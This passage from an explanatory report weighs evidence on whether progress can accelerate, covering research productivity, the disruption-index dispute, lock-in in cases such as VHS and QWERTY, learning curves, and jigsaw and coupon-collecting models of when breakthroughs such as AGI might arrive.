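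Between 1945 and 2010, the average fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. For patents in computing and communications, it fell from 0.30 to 0.06 between 1980 and 2010. Titles also shifted from verbs such as "produce" and "determine" to verbs such as "improve" and "enhance". Researchers increasingly cited older work, their own work and a narrower range of work by others.

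The number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed about the same each year, even as the total rose sharply. That would mean a much larger effort was producing breakthroughs at about the same rate, which resembles the pattern in chips.

### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Vincent Holst and colleagues at two Belgian universities think most of the decline comes from faulty data. A paper with no listed references gets a score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it, since nobody can cite references it doesn't have. They checked 100 such papers and 100 such patents. The Economist reported that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references, which the database had missed. These errors are more common among older works, so they make the past look more disruptive than it was.

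*Nature* published their criticism on 12 August 2026. According to its title, such errors "can partially drive" the decline, but Vincent Ginis, who led the research, told his university, VUB, that almost all of the decline disappears after correction. He added that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking.

*Nature* published a reply by the original authors on the same day. In an earlier version of it, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) object that the critics used a different database, SciSciNet, with nearly three times as many papers without references. A fifth of the works they could check there were not research, and the database included 456 *For Dummies* guides. Of the critics' 100 sampled papers, 48 were also in Web of Science, the database behind the original study, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there.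 Holst replies that his team reconstructed the Web of Science analysis and that the criticism still holds. Funk says they did so improperly. Others can't easily check, because Web of Science isn't openly available.

Park and colleagues also ran the critics' own statistical model, which treats works without references separately. The index still fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. They point out that 0.082 is nearly the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one, but it is far smaller than the original falls of 0.48 in the social sciences and 0.36 in the physical sciences. The model also adjusts for other changes in citation habits, so missing references may not explain the whole difference. Both sides could be largely right, because most of the measured decline in papers disappears but the remainder is statistically significant.

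The index has other problems. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that the average score should fall just because there is ever more work to cite. In their reanalysis, disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, found that the original data lacked many patent citations. After restoring them, they found that disruption had risen in several fields of information technology.

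On the other side, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Some examine wording, or how often new firms displace established ones, rather than citations. The original three authors co-wrote the paper. Many of the studies share the same index or databases, so they amount to fewer than 105 independent confirmations.

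Average disruptiveness has probably declined somewhat, but the near-total collapse reported in 2023 is unreliable. The finding that the number of breakthroughs held steady is even less reliable, because missing references produce the extreme scores that this count depends on. The index also doesn't measure the speed of progress, so a field could advance quickly through papers like Kohn and Sham's, which make earlier work more useful rather than obsolete.

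### Replies to the productivity figures

Bloom's figures don't depend on citations, although the medical ones use publications to measure effort. Critics have raised other objections. One, from the blog Nintil, is that the chip data combine very different companies, such as Broadcom and the chip manufacturer TSMC. This could easily change the size of the estimated fall in research productivity. But the fall would disappear only if Bloom and colleagues had missed about 94 percent of the relevant research in 1971, or overcounted recent research just as badly.

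Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious difficulty in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input were rising. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady, though it should have weakened if firms were now patenting smaller improvements. The decline was in the growth that patents don't account for.

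If Fort and colleagues are right, something other than a shortage of ideas is holding back the economy. The magazine Asterisk suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. Extra researchers, human or AI, might then add less to growth than Bloom's figures imply. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* discusses this possibility. This objection weakens the whole-economy figure more than those for chips and corn, because Bloom and colleagues measured those improvements directly instead of inferring them from growth.

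Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questioned in 2017 whether constant percentage growth is a fair standard for research productivity. By 2014, chip researchers were adding about 3 million times as many transistors per chip each year as in 1971, with 18 times the effort. In absolute terms, each researcher achieved about 165,000 times as much, so it sounds perverse to call this a fall in productivity.

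For a claim about acceleration, however, percentage growth is the right standard. It also has the advantage that rescaling the measure of technology, such as by taking its square root, can change φ a good deal but never move it from one side of 1 to the other. For example, if engineers counted the transistors along one edge of a chip instead of over its whole area, the count would be the square root of the old one, and the estimate of φ would drop from 0.81 to 0.61.

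### Can research effort outrun the decline?

Progress can stay fast while research productivity falls, as long as effort grows quickly enough. The Progress Forum post *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues that ideas get harder to find, but people also get better at finding them and put more into the search, so growth depends on the balance between these effects.

With φ at 0.81, keeping the percentage growth rate steady takes 14 percent more research effort each time the transistor count doubles. With φ at −2, it takes eight times the effort each time the whole economy's productivity doubles. Growth accelerates only if effort rises faster than this. Research effort on chips grew just fast enough to hold the rate steady for four decades, but effort across the American economy grew too slowly to do so, and productivity growth fell by almost half between the 1930s and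 the 2000s.

This is strong evidence against premise 2 of the argument for early arrival, the claim that help from past advances and any growth in research effort together more than make up for rising difficulty. But it covers averages over decades in mature fields and a rich economy, so it doesn't rule out acceleration in a young field or after a sudden large increase in the supply of researchers.

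This evidence is less of a problem for premise 1, that advances help with later ones. In chips, φ is well above zero, and even a φ of −2 for the whole economy would mean only that rising difficulty outweighs the help from earlier advances.

The figures provide little evidence about bottlenecks, physical ceilings or the habits of forecasters, which are the subjects of the other three premises. They do show a risk in extending a steady trend, because if research effort stops growing, a forecaster who projects Moore's law forward will expect the next chips too soon. A technology that is useless until its last component is in place could still arrive suddenly in a field where research productivity has been falling for years.

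## Do network effects speed up invention or only adoption?

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. A telephone, for example, is useless if nobody else has one. Network effects can make a product spread very fast once it is ahead, but they can also keep a better product from spreading. Both are effects on adoption, which is separate from how soon something is invented.

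Long before he published his theory of recombination, W. Brian Arthur worked out how such contests end. His argument appeared in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which became *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). He said on a podcast by the venture capital firm a16z that he sent the paper to four leading journals in turn. Reviewers kept replying that they could find no fault in it but it wasn't economics.

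### Arthur's model of two competing technologies

In the model, people replace worn-out equipment one at a time. Each must immediately choose technology A or technology B, and then keeps it. Half are R-buyers, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-buyers, who naturally prefer B. Each adopter of a technology makes it more valuable to later buyers. An observer knows all the payoffs but not the order in which people arrive, so to him the next buyer is equally likely to be either type.

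Here is a version with made-up numbers, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology.

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-buyer | 10 + n_A | 6.5 + n_B |
| S-buyer | 4.5 + n_A | 10 + n_B |

At first everyone buys their favourite, so A's lead rises by one with each R-buyer and falls by one with each S-buyer. But if enough R-buyers happen to arrive close together, A gets 6 ahead. The next S-buyer still prefers B by 5.5 points, but A's extra users are worth 6 points to her, so she buys A. R-buyers already prefer A, so from then on everyone buys A and its lead keeps growing. Likewise, if B gets 4 ahead, everyone after that buys B, because R-buyers prefer A by only 3.5 points.

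So the lead wanders at random until it hits +6 or −4. By the standard result for a fair coin-tossing game, A wins with probability 4/(4 + 6), or 40 percent, and the contest lasts 24 purchases on average. In general, if R-buyers prefer A by p points and gain r from each earlier adopter, while S-buyers prefer B by q points and gain s, A's chance of winning is about

(p/r) / (p/r + q/s).

The observer can be sure that one technology will take over, but he can't tell which. He could predict the outcome much better if popularity made a technology less attractive, for instance by using up the best sites for dams. Buyers would then choose whichever technology was behind, and the shares would settle at half each.

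Buyers in this model don't look ahead, and nobody owns A or B, so no company can cut its price to win early customers. Arthur also notes that both technologies can survive if the benefit from extra adopters eventually levels off.

### How the worse technology can win

Lock-in can happen without an accident. Suppose all buyers are alike, and technology A is worth 10 + n_A to each new buyer while B is worth 8 + 3n_B, where n_A and n_B count earlier buyers. The first buyer picks A because 10 beats 8, and everyone after her does the same. After ten sales, A is worth 20 to the next buyer and B is still worth 8. If the first ten buyers had chosen B, it would be worth 38. A subsidy of just over 2 points would have persuaded the first buyer to choose B, and later buyers would have chosen it without a subsidy. After ten sales of A, persuading the next buyer takes more than 12 points, and each further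 sale adds another point.

Lock-in can delay a better technology, and Arthur thinks something like this may have happened to the steam car. Between 1896 and 1898, one or two petrol designs in North America were temporarily better than steam cars, and larger manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol. Engineers then gained more experience with petrol engines and developed them further than steam engines. Arthur cites a 1970 NASA study that concluded a steam-powered car could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more to fuel. The study assessed a design on paper, so it is weak evidence that steam would have been better in practice. But the mechanism is plausible, because engineers mostly improve the products people are buying.

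### VHS and Betamax

Sony launched its Betamax video recorder in 1975, and JVC launched the incompatible VHS a year later. *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) reports that Betamax had 58 percent of the market in 1975–77, fell behind in 1978, and by 1984 was selling only a quarter as many machines as VHS. Betamax sales rose for most of that time, but its share shrank every year. Rental shops stocked more tapes for the more common machine, which gave new customers a reason to choose it.

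On the podcast, Arthur says that Betamax was better and that many small events put VHS slightly ahead. Cusumano and colleagues disagree with both claims. The two formats descended from the same Sony machine, the U-Matic, and were close in cost and performance. JVC got its lead by signing up other manufacturers, helped by the mass-production capacity of its parent company, Matsushita. Akio Morita, then Sony's president, later admitted that Sony should have worked harder to sign them up.

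Betamax lost to VHS despite its early lead. Park (2004), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, simulated alternative histories of the American market and found no critical mass that made a format's lead irreversible. That finding is hard to reconcile with the sharp barriers in Arthur's simplest model, though Arthur expects them to become less sharp when buyers' preferences vary more widely.

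Network effects had little to do with inventing the video recorder. Ampex, a small Californian company, built one for broadcasters in 1956 and priced it at more than $50,000. Japanese firms then spent nearly two decades making recorders smaller and cheaper before there were any home users to form a network. Once people began buying recorders for the home, network effects helped determine which format they chose.

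Agreeing on a standard may have delayed the home video recorder. Around 1970, Sony seemed ready to make a smaller recorder that might have appealed to households. Matsushita and JVC couldn't yet mass-produce that design, so the three firms settled on the bulkier U-Matic, which sold to schools and other institutions instead.

### Is QWERTY the wrong keyboard?

The most famous supposed case of lock-in to a worse technology is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985) traces its history in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his early typewriter because the metal bars carrying the letters kept jamming. Remington began making the machine in 1873, but at the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States. Rival machines avoided the jamming, and some had a more sensible layout. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling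 on QWERTY.

David gives three reasons. Typists' training had to match the machines, so employers wanted the keyboard that most typists knew, and typists wanted to learn the one that most employers owned. The whole system became cheaper to use as more people joined it. Retraining typists cost more than changing keyboards, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. He concludes that the market standardised too early on "the wrong system".

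His main evidence that it was wrong is the keyboard that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. According to a US Navy experiment from the 1940s, retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found almost no good evidence that the Dvorak keyboard layout is better than QWERTY. In a Navy experiment, fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 percent, while eighteen given more practice on QWERTY improved by only 28 percent. But the Navy report compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, while for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the early tests alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. According to a later researcher, the experiment was run by August Dvorak, who designed the layout.

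That researcher, Earle Strong, ran his own test for the US government in 1956. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to get back to their old speed on the new keyboard. He then gave them further training alongside ten matched QWERTY typists, and the QWERTY group improved faster. The sample was small, but the design was much fairer than the Navy's.

QWERTY may even have been the better layout at first. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that Sholes kept neighbouring typebars from jamming by giving them letters that rarely occur together. Typing the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* would make neighbouring typebars strike in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. Computers have no typebars, so this advantage can't explain why people still use QWERTY on them.

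The time needed to retrain can probably explain why typists stay with QWERTY. In a 1973 study at Western Electric, six typists were 2.6 percent faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of training. At that rate, a typist would have to type for about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work, to make up the training time. If Dvorak's advantage is that small, it makes sense for trained typists not to switch, and the world has lost very little because they haven't.

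So QWERTY is good evidence that standards persist, but poor evidence that markets get stuck with much worse ones. In a later reply to critics, David points out that judging the harm from lock-in means comparing whole alternative histories, not just where each one ends. That is fair, but it makes his original claim hard to establish. Arthur now says that lock-ins tend to last for a while and then become obsolete. For example, Microsoft dominated personal computing in the 1980s, but other companies came to dominate the web. The delay may therefore last only until a new kind of product makes the old competition between standards irrelevant.

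### When adoption improves the technology

A keyboard doesn't get any better because more people use it. Many other technologies do, because manufacturers learn from making them. In 1936, Theodore Wright proposed that unit cost falls as a power of cumulative production, which is the total number of units ever made:

C(x) = C(1) · x^(−b).

Here x is cumulative production and C(x) is the cost of a unit at that point. Each doubling of x multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, this multiplier is about 0.8, so the cost falls by about 20 percent.

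| Doublings | Cumulative production | Unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% |
| 5 | 32 | 33% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11% |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1.2% |

This learning curve doesn't make progress accelerate. If a factory makes the same number of units every year, its cumulative production doubles in the second year, but the tenth doubling takes 512 years. Costs keep falling quickly only if production keeps growing.

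Lower costs can increase cumulative production, because more people can then afford the product. For cumulative production to keep growing at a steady percentage rate, yearly sales have to double each time it doubles. If each doubling lowers the price by 20 percent, then each 20 percent fall in price has to double yearly sales. Growth slows if sales rise by less than that, and if they rise by more, growth speeds up and costs fall faster.

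This is the growth equation from the beginning of the report in another form. Suppose price follows cost, and sales are proportional to C^(−ε), where ε is the percentage rise in sales for each 1 percent fall in price, when the changes are small. Then

dx/dt = k · x^(bε),

and bε plays the role that φ plays for knowledge. With b = 0.32, growth is hyperbolic only if ε is above about 3.1, which means that customers have to be very sensitive to price. A product might pass that test while it is opening up new markets, but it can't do so once nearly everyone who could use it has one. Subsidies or rising incomes can also push sales up faster than price alone would.

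### How well do learning curves predict costs?

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested Wright's formula against several rivals, using cost and production data for 62 technologies. One rival was a generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage every year, regardless of how much is produced.

Both formulas predicted costs about equally well. The square root of the logarithmic error typically grew by 2.5 percent for each year ahead that was forecast. If the error starts near zero, a 20-year forecast therefore has about four times the logarithmic error of a 10-year one. The forecasts are accurate enough to be useful over short horizons, but these results may slightly overstate the method's accuracy. Technologies that failed early tend to leave short records, so a database like this probably contains too many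 successes.

The link between Wright's law and Moore's law also makes it hard to tell what causes costs to fall. Suppose production doubles every two years, and costs fall by 20 percent every two years because university chemists keep finding better materials. Plotted against cumulative production, costs will follow a perfect 20 percent learning curve, even if the manufacturers have learned nothing. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed out this coincidence earlier, and Nagy and colleagues found that real technologies come close to it. Causation can also run the other way, because falling costs attract buyers and so raise production.

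Whether production causes the fall in cost hardly matters to a forecaster who expects the old trends to continue, but it matters a great deal to a government that wants to make a technology cheaper by buying more of it. If production is the cause, doubling orders will bring the next price cut forward. If chemistry research is the cause, the government would do better to pay for more of that research. A sudden jump in orders for an outside reason, such as a war, is a better test than a smooth trend, because two smooth trends can move together by coincidence.

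### Solar power and early arrival

Solar panels are the usual example of this loop. They have become far cheaper since the 1970s as production has grown, and official forecasters repeatedly underestimated installations by a wide margin. Governments subsidised much of the early demand, so falling prices weren't the only reason demand grew.

A forecaster who knows exactly how a technology's cost depends on production can still get the date of a cost reduction badly wrong if he leaves out the effect of cost on production. Suppose the world has 100 gigawatts of solar panels and will add 30 this year. If he expects it to add 30 every year, he will predict 400 gigawatts in ten years. If falling costs instead make yearly additions grow by 25 percent a year, the total will reach 400 in less than six. When each doubling of the total cuts the cost by 20 percent, the two doublings from 100 to 400 gigawatts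 cut it by 36 percent in either case, but growing additions bring that cut more than four years earlier.

Solar supports premise 5 of the argument for early arrival, that forecasters leave out the speed-up. It supports premise 2 less strongly, because steady exponential growth in additions was enough to beat the forecast in the example.

### Do better-connected people invent more?

Connections between people can also help inventors directly. More people means more potential inventors, and because many people can use the same idea at once, better communication lets each inventor build on more of what the others know.

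In 1970, Sony, Matsushita and JVC agreed to share their video patents, while Philips stayed out. Six home video recorder formats were in development in 1974. The two that succeeded came from Sony and JVC, and both built on the shared U-Matic design. This is one small case, but it fits the idea that connected firms invent better products. Matsushita's own format failed even though the company had joined the agreement, so sharing patents was not enough to make a format succeed.

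Large cities tend to produce more patents per person than small ones, but inventive people also move to large cities, and firms put their laboratories there. Patent counts therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from inventors meeting each other and how much comes from cities attracting them. Connections among inventors plausibly speed up invention, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that network effects speed up adoption.

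Connection can also reduce the number of things people try. Arthur suggests thinking of his buyers as explorers who learn what each technology can do by adopting it. Once the market locks in to A, people stop exploring B. The six teams working on incompatible video recorders wasted a good deal of effort, but they also tried six designs, four of which turned out to have serious flaws. If the industry had agreed on one of those four in 1974, a good home recorder might have arrived later than it did.

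## Why might a breakthrough come suddenly, like the end of a jigsaw puzzle?

People doing a large jigsaw puzzle often work slowly for weeks and then finish in a rush. If research on a technology goes the same way, a forecaster who judges by the pace so far will predict too late an arrival date, even if nobody gets any better at research.

A physicist writes on a University of Waikato blog that he spent three months on a 1,000-piece jigsaw of a Paris street map. The edge and the Seine were easy, but the streets went slower and slower, and on some nights he struggled to place three pieces. Then he placed the last 50 in one evening. With 50 pieces left, there were only 50 holes to try, and each piece he placed left one fewer.

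### Early uses of the comparison

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi compared science to a jigsaw puzzle in *The Logic of Liberty* (1951). The example may be a few years older than the book. Jacobs (1997) notes in *Michael Polanyi and Spontaneous Order, 1941-1951* that several of the book's essays had already appeared in journals, and quotes a phrase from a 1947 essay that also appears in the book, just before the puzzle.

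Polanyi told the story again in *The Republic of Science* (1962). Someone needs a giant puzzle finished as fast as possible and hires helpers. Dividing the pieces among them would be useless, because few of the pieces in each share would fit together. Giving each helper a full copy would be little better than having one person do it. The helpers should work on the same puzzle in sight of one another, so that whenever one fits a piece, the others can look for the next step it makes possible. If a manager directed every move, the group would be no faster than the manager alone.

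Polanyi wanted to show that scientists coordinate their work best without central control. His puzzle also illustrates premise 1 of the argument for early arrival, that earlier advances help with later ones. But he didn't argue that the last pieces go in fastest, or use the puzzle to predict when a discovery would come.

The blog post *On Puzzles (1950-1979)* (2021) quotes two scientists who compared science to solving a jigsaw puzzle. In lectures published in 1954, after his death, the astronomer Edwin Hubble compared scientific laws to the pieces, and theories to the local patterns that a few pieces suggest. He said scientists test a theory by completing its pattern with pieces they haven't used yet. The physicist George Thomson wrote in 1961 that scientists assemble groups of pieces before they know where each group belongs in the picture.

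More recent writers use the comparison to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that matches the full range of human thinking) could arrive early. The forum post *What would it look like if it looked like AGI was very near* looks back on 2021 as a year when all the pieces for AGI already existed, and asks why so few people saw what was coming. But the physicist had all the pieces of the jigsaw puzzle on the first day and still needed three months, so the argument also needs a reason to think that fitting the pieces together will be quick.

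### How fast is the end?

Suppose the time it takes to place a piece is proportional to the number of pieces left. For a puzzle of n pieces, the total time is then proportional to

n + (n − 1) + … + 2 + 1 ≈ n²/2.

A puzzle with twice as many pieces takes about four times as long, as the physicist guessed. Once people have placed a share x of the pieces, they have used a share 1 − (1 − x)² of the total time. This share reaches one half when x = 1 − √0.5, so people place only about 29 percent of the pieces in the first half of the total time.

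A forecaster who assumes this average pace will continue expects the whole puzzle to take 0.5/0.29 times the true time, or 71 percent too long. The table shows the same method's estimates at other points.

| Time used | Pieces placed | Forecast of total time | Forecast of time left, compared with the true time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13% | 187% of the true total | 2.2 times as long |
| 50% | 29% | 171% | 2.4 times |
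| 75% | 50% | 150% | 3 times |
| 90% | 68% | 132% | 4.2 times |
| 99% | 90% | 110% | 11 times |

As the pieces go in, a forecast based on the average pace so far gets closer to the true finishing date, but its error grows relative to the time left. When 90 percent of the pieces are in place, someone using that average would expect the rest to take 11 times as long as it will. Someone using only the latest pace would still expect it to take twice as long as it will, but this relative error stays the same as the puzzle nears completion.

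The rule fits the end of the Paris puzzle fairly well but the beginning badly. It implies that the last 50 pieces take 0.25 percent of the total time, or about a quarter of an evening if he worked every night for three months. It also implies that the first 50 pieces should have taken about nine evenings, but the edge was easy because each edge piece joins only two others. So a real puzzle can go quickly at the start and end but slowly in the middle, and a forecaster who extrapolates from the speed of the edge will be too optimistic.

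### When a device needs all its parts

A device can also arrive suddenly because it is useless until every part exists. Nobody could navigate by GPS, for example, before there were receivers. Such sudden arrivals can happen even if the later parts are no easier to make than the earlier ones.

Suppose a device needs ten parts, and inventors work on them independently. If each part is ready with probability p, all ten are ready with probability p¹⁰. In the table, each part's chance of being ready starts at 50% and rises by three percentage points a year.

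| Year | Chance that a given part is ready | Chance that all ten are ready |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 65% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 80% | 11% |
| 15 | 95% | 60% |

The parts improve at the same steady rate throughout, but the chance of a working device rises by about one percentage point in the first five years and by almost 50 points in the last five. Anyone who judges progress by whether the device works will see almost no progress for a decade.

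Such a device can also arrive later than expected. Experts asked about a typical part will tell a forecaster that it has an even chance of being ready in year 0. The device doesn't have an even chance until after year 14, because it has to wait for the slowest of the ten parts. Needing every part makes the arrival sudden, but whether the device arrives before or after the forecast depends on what the forecaster was tracking.

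A breakthrough can also be delayed if its parts have no use of their own, because nobody may be willing to pay for a part that is worthless without nine others. Arthur and Polak's simulated circuits built up to an adder only because the simpler circuits were worth keeping on their own.

The calculation also assumes that the parts are independent. If one discovery would supply all ten, the device has the same 80 percent chance as each part, rather than 11 percent.

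### How well connected do the puzzlers have to be?

Polanyi's helpers can all see the same table, but most researchers know only a few other researchers. In *Jigsaw percolation*, Brummitt, Chatterjee and colleagues (2015) asked what kinds of social network allow people to solve a puzzle when each person holds one piece.

Their model has two networks with the same members. In the people graph, a link joins two people who know each other. In the puzzle graph, a link joins two people whose pieces fit together. Two people with both links merge their pieces into a cluster. Two clusters then merge if someone in one knows someone in the other and if a piece in one fits a piece in the other. The two acquaintances needn't hold the matching pieces themselves, because they can introduce the people who do.

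Suppose Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee hold four puzzle pieces that fit together in a row, in that order. Ann knows Ben and Cal, and Ben knows Dee. At first only Ann and Ben can combine their pieces, because they are the only two who know each other and hold matching pieces. Cal can then join them because he knows Ann and his piece fits Ben's. Dee can join next because she knows Ben and her piece fits Cal's. Now suppose Ann knows Dee but not Ben, and the other acquaintances stay the same. Everyone is still connected through acquaintances, but no two people who know each other hold matching pieces, so no pieces are ever joined.

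Large networks show the same contrast between failure and full success. Brummitt and colleagues simulated 1,000 people whose pieces form a ring, so that each piece fits two others. They gave every pair of people the same chance of knowing each other. The network solved the puzzle half the time when this chance was about 11 percent, or about 110 acquaintances per person. Around ten acquaintances each would usually be enough to connect everybody indirectly, so a connected network can still be far too sparse to solve the puzzle.

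For very large networks, they proved that the chance of any two people knowing each other must exceed a threshold that falls roughly in proportion to 1/ln n, where n is the number of people. The threshold falls so slowly that each person needs more acquaintances as the network grows. A network almost certainly puts the whole puzzle together if it is above the threshold and almost certainly fails if it is below.

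They also tried power-law networks, in which most people have few acquaintances and a small number have a great many. Networks of scientific collaborators look roughly like this. If each piece of a puzzle fits only a limited number of others, such a network's chance of solving it falls to zero as the network grows, because the few well-connected people can't make up for everyone else's lack of contacts.

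This result is a reason to doubt the model more than scientists' ability to solve puzzles, since Brummitt and colleagues acknowledge that real collaboration networks do solve them. They suggest studying puzzles in which some pieces fit many others. In the extreme case, one central piece fits all the rest, and any connected network can solve the puzzle. The model also gives each person exactly one piece that nobody else has, whereas researchers know many things, and much of what they know is published.

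### The threshold for random puzzles

Cooley, Kapetanopoulos and Makai (2018), in *The sharp threshold for jigsaw percolation in random graphs*, let chance decide which pieces fit together as well as who knows whom. If p₁ is the probability that two people know each other and p₂ the probability that two pieces fit, the threshold is

p₁p₂ = 1/(4n ln n),

provided that each network is connected. Slivken (2015), in *Jigsaw percolation on Erdös-Rényi random graphs*, had already shown that the constant, here 1/4, lies somewhere between about 0.007 and 1.64.

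If a million people each hold a piece that fits 20 others on average, the formula gives a threshold of about 905 acquaintances per person. With 10 percent fewer acquaintances, no cluster should grow beyond about 28 pieces, but with 10 percent more, some cluster passes that size and then almost certainly takes in all million pieces. These figures are approximate because the theorem is exact only in the limit of very large networks.

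The change is abrupt because clusters face a bottleneck at about 2 ln n pieces, or 28 in this example. The people in a small cluster have few acquaintances and their pieces have few open edges, so the cluster often can't merge with another. A larger cluster has more of both, and once past the bottleneck it is unlikely to stop growing.

If everyone gained nine acquaintances a year, the largest cluster would stay below about 28 pieces for most of a century. An observer who measured progress by the largest cluster would put it at less than 0.003 percent, even just before the network became able to solve the whole puzzle. This would be more surprising than the fast finish of an ordinary jigsaw puzzle, where the observer can at least see the pieces going in. But the mathematics is about whether a network can finish, and can't be used to predict when it will. It also assumes that links are spread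 at random, and the power-law result shows that this assumption is important.

### Research has no picture on the box

All these calculations assume a fixed number of pieces, but researchers seldom know that number, and a wrong guess can greatly change their estimate of the time remaining. If the time to place each piece is proportional to the number left, and researchers have placed 500 of 1,000 pieces, the remaining work will take a third as long as the work so far. If there are actually 2,000 pieces, it will take 1.3 times as long as the work so far, which is almost four times the estimate for 1,000.

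Some research resembles a jigsaw puzzle. Biologists assembling a genome know that there is a solution and what it consists of. In *What puzzle are you in?*, Yanai and Lercher (2022) put genome assembly in the same class as finding a protein's three-dimensional structure. Other problems require a logical insight, a connection to another field, or giving up a hidden assumption. Yanai and Lercher argue that researchers in the middle of a project can't be sure which sort of problem they have.

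Yanai and Lercher say that their projects often begin with an optimistic view of the problem as a jigsaw puzzle. In one project, they set out to predict which molecules an enzyme acts on, and expected to adapt a method they had already built. They soon found that they had far too few examples of molecules that an enzyme doesn't bind. They had to work out how to create useful ones, and then borrow ideas from language processing to improve the results. A forecaster who asks researchers how many pieces are missing may be recording the researchers' initial optimism.

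Researchers sometimes also throw away pieces they need. CRISPR, a defence system in bacteria, puzzled biologists because its DNA has short repeated sequences separated by other short sequences. They studied the repeats and dismissed the sequences in between as unimportant. The dismissed sequences turned out to match the DNA of viruses and other threats, and to carry the information the defence depends on.

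Other pieces seem to fit but are false. In 1957 Francis Crick and two colleagues tried to explain how DNA, with four chemical letters, specifies 20 amino acids. They assumed that the letters form three-letter words, and that a cell must be able to tell where each word begins without punctuation. These assumptions allow at most 20 words, which matched the number of amino acids, but the code was wrong.

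False pieces slow the work and make it speed up much less toward the end. Suppose a box holds 1,000 real pieces and 1,000 from another puzzle, and people fill each hole by trying the pieces that are left. The job takes three times as long as it would with the real pieces alone, and they must find even the last real piece among 1,001. Halfway through the total time, they have placed 42 percent of the real pieces, compared with 29 percent if there were no false ones. A forecaster who extrapolates from their average pace so far would therefore overestimate the total time by 19 percent instead of 71 percent.

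*On Puzzles (1950-1979)* also quotes the biochemist Erwin Chargaff, who went further in 1975. He thought the pieces of science had never fitted perfectly, so scientists built smaller puzzles in which the pieces fitted better. If he was right, completing one small puzzle quickly needn't bring the large one any closer to completion.

### Why collecting coupons gives the opposite forecast

A collector wants all 1,000 coupons in a set. Each draw gives her one at random, and she can't swap duplicates. When k coupons are missing, she needs an average of 1,000/k draws to find a new one, so the first coupon takes one draw and the last takes an average of 1,000.

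She needs about 7,485 draws on average to complete the set, but she has half of it after 693, or 9 percent of the total. A forecaster who extrapolates her pace at that point expects her to finish after about 1,390 draws, but she will need more than five times as many. Even after half of all the draws, when she has 976 coupons, his forecast is still only about half the true total.

Each piece placed in a jigsaw puzzle leaves one fewer wrong piece to search through for the next spot, whereas each new coupon a collector finds makes her next draw more likely to be a duplicate. Coupon collecting is like fishing in the pond Jones uses to explain a negative φ, where each catch makes the next harder.

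Making a system reliable is often more like collecting coupons than finishing a jigsaw puzzle. Engineers find and fix the common faults early, then wait longer and longer for the rare ones. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar point in a 2023 interview quoted in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*. He said his Tesla seemed able to do everything a driver does, but was clearly far from reliable enough. He thought AI models might be in the same position.

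One technology can follow both patterns. Its inventors may put together a first working version suddenly, as with the end of a jigsaw puzzle, and its manufacturers may then spend years fixing rare faults. A forecaster has to decide whether he is predicting the date of the first working version or the date of a reliable product.

### Seven missing capabilities

In Transpolitica's *The question of urgency*, the futurist David Wood imagines that everyone agrees AI lacks exactly seven capabilities it would need to match human thinking, and that some researchers have a credible idea for supplying one of them. The researchers may find the problem harder than they expected and fail. They may succeed and still have six capabilities left to supply. Or they may find that the same work has also supplied several of the others, because the capabilities were less separate than they looked.

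These outcomes lead to very different dates. Suppose each problem takes three years and researchers tackle them one at a time. If the seven are separate, the work takes 21 years. If solving the first also solves three of the others, it takes 12. If all seven come from a single underlying problem, it takes three.

Even when people work on every problem at once, they are more likely to solve them all within a given time if the problems depend on one another. Suppose each of seven problems has a 70 percent chance of being solved within ten years. If all seven are independent, the chance of solving them all is 0.7⁷, or about 8 percent. If they reduce to two independent problems, the chance is 49 percent, and if they reduce to one, it is 70 percent. The list of problems and the difficulty of each are the same in all three cases.

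Forecasters can't easily tell in advance how separate such items are. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT 5* raises this question about sample efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. People learn to drive in a few dozen hours, pick up a new job, and work out the rule of a visual puzzle from two examples. These might all draw on one skill, but the author suspects that "sample efficiency" is a crude label for several abilities. A forecaster can therefore make the list too long by counting one ability several times, or too short by grouping several abilities under one name.

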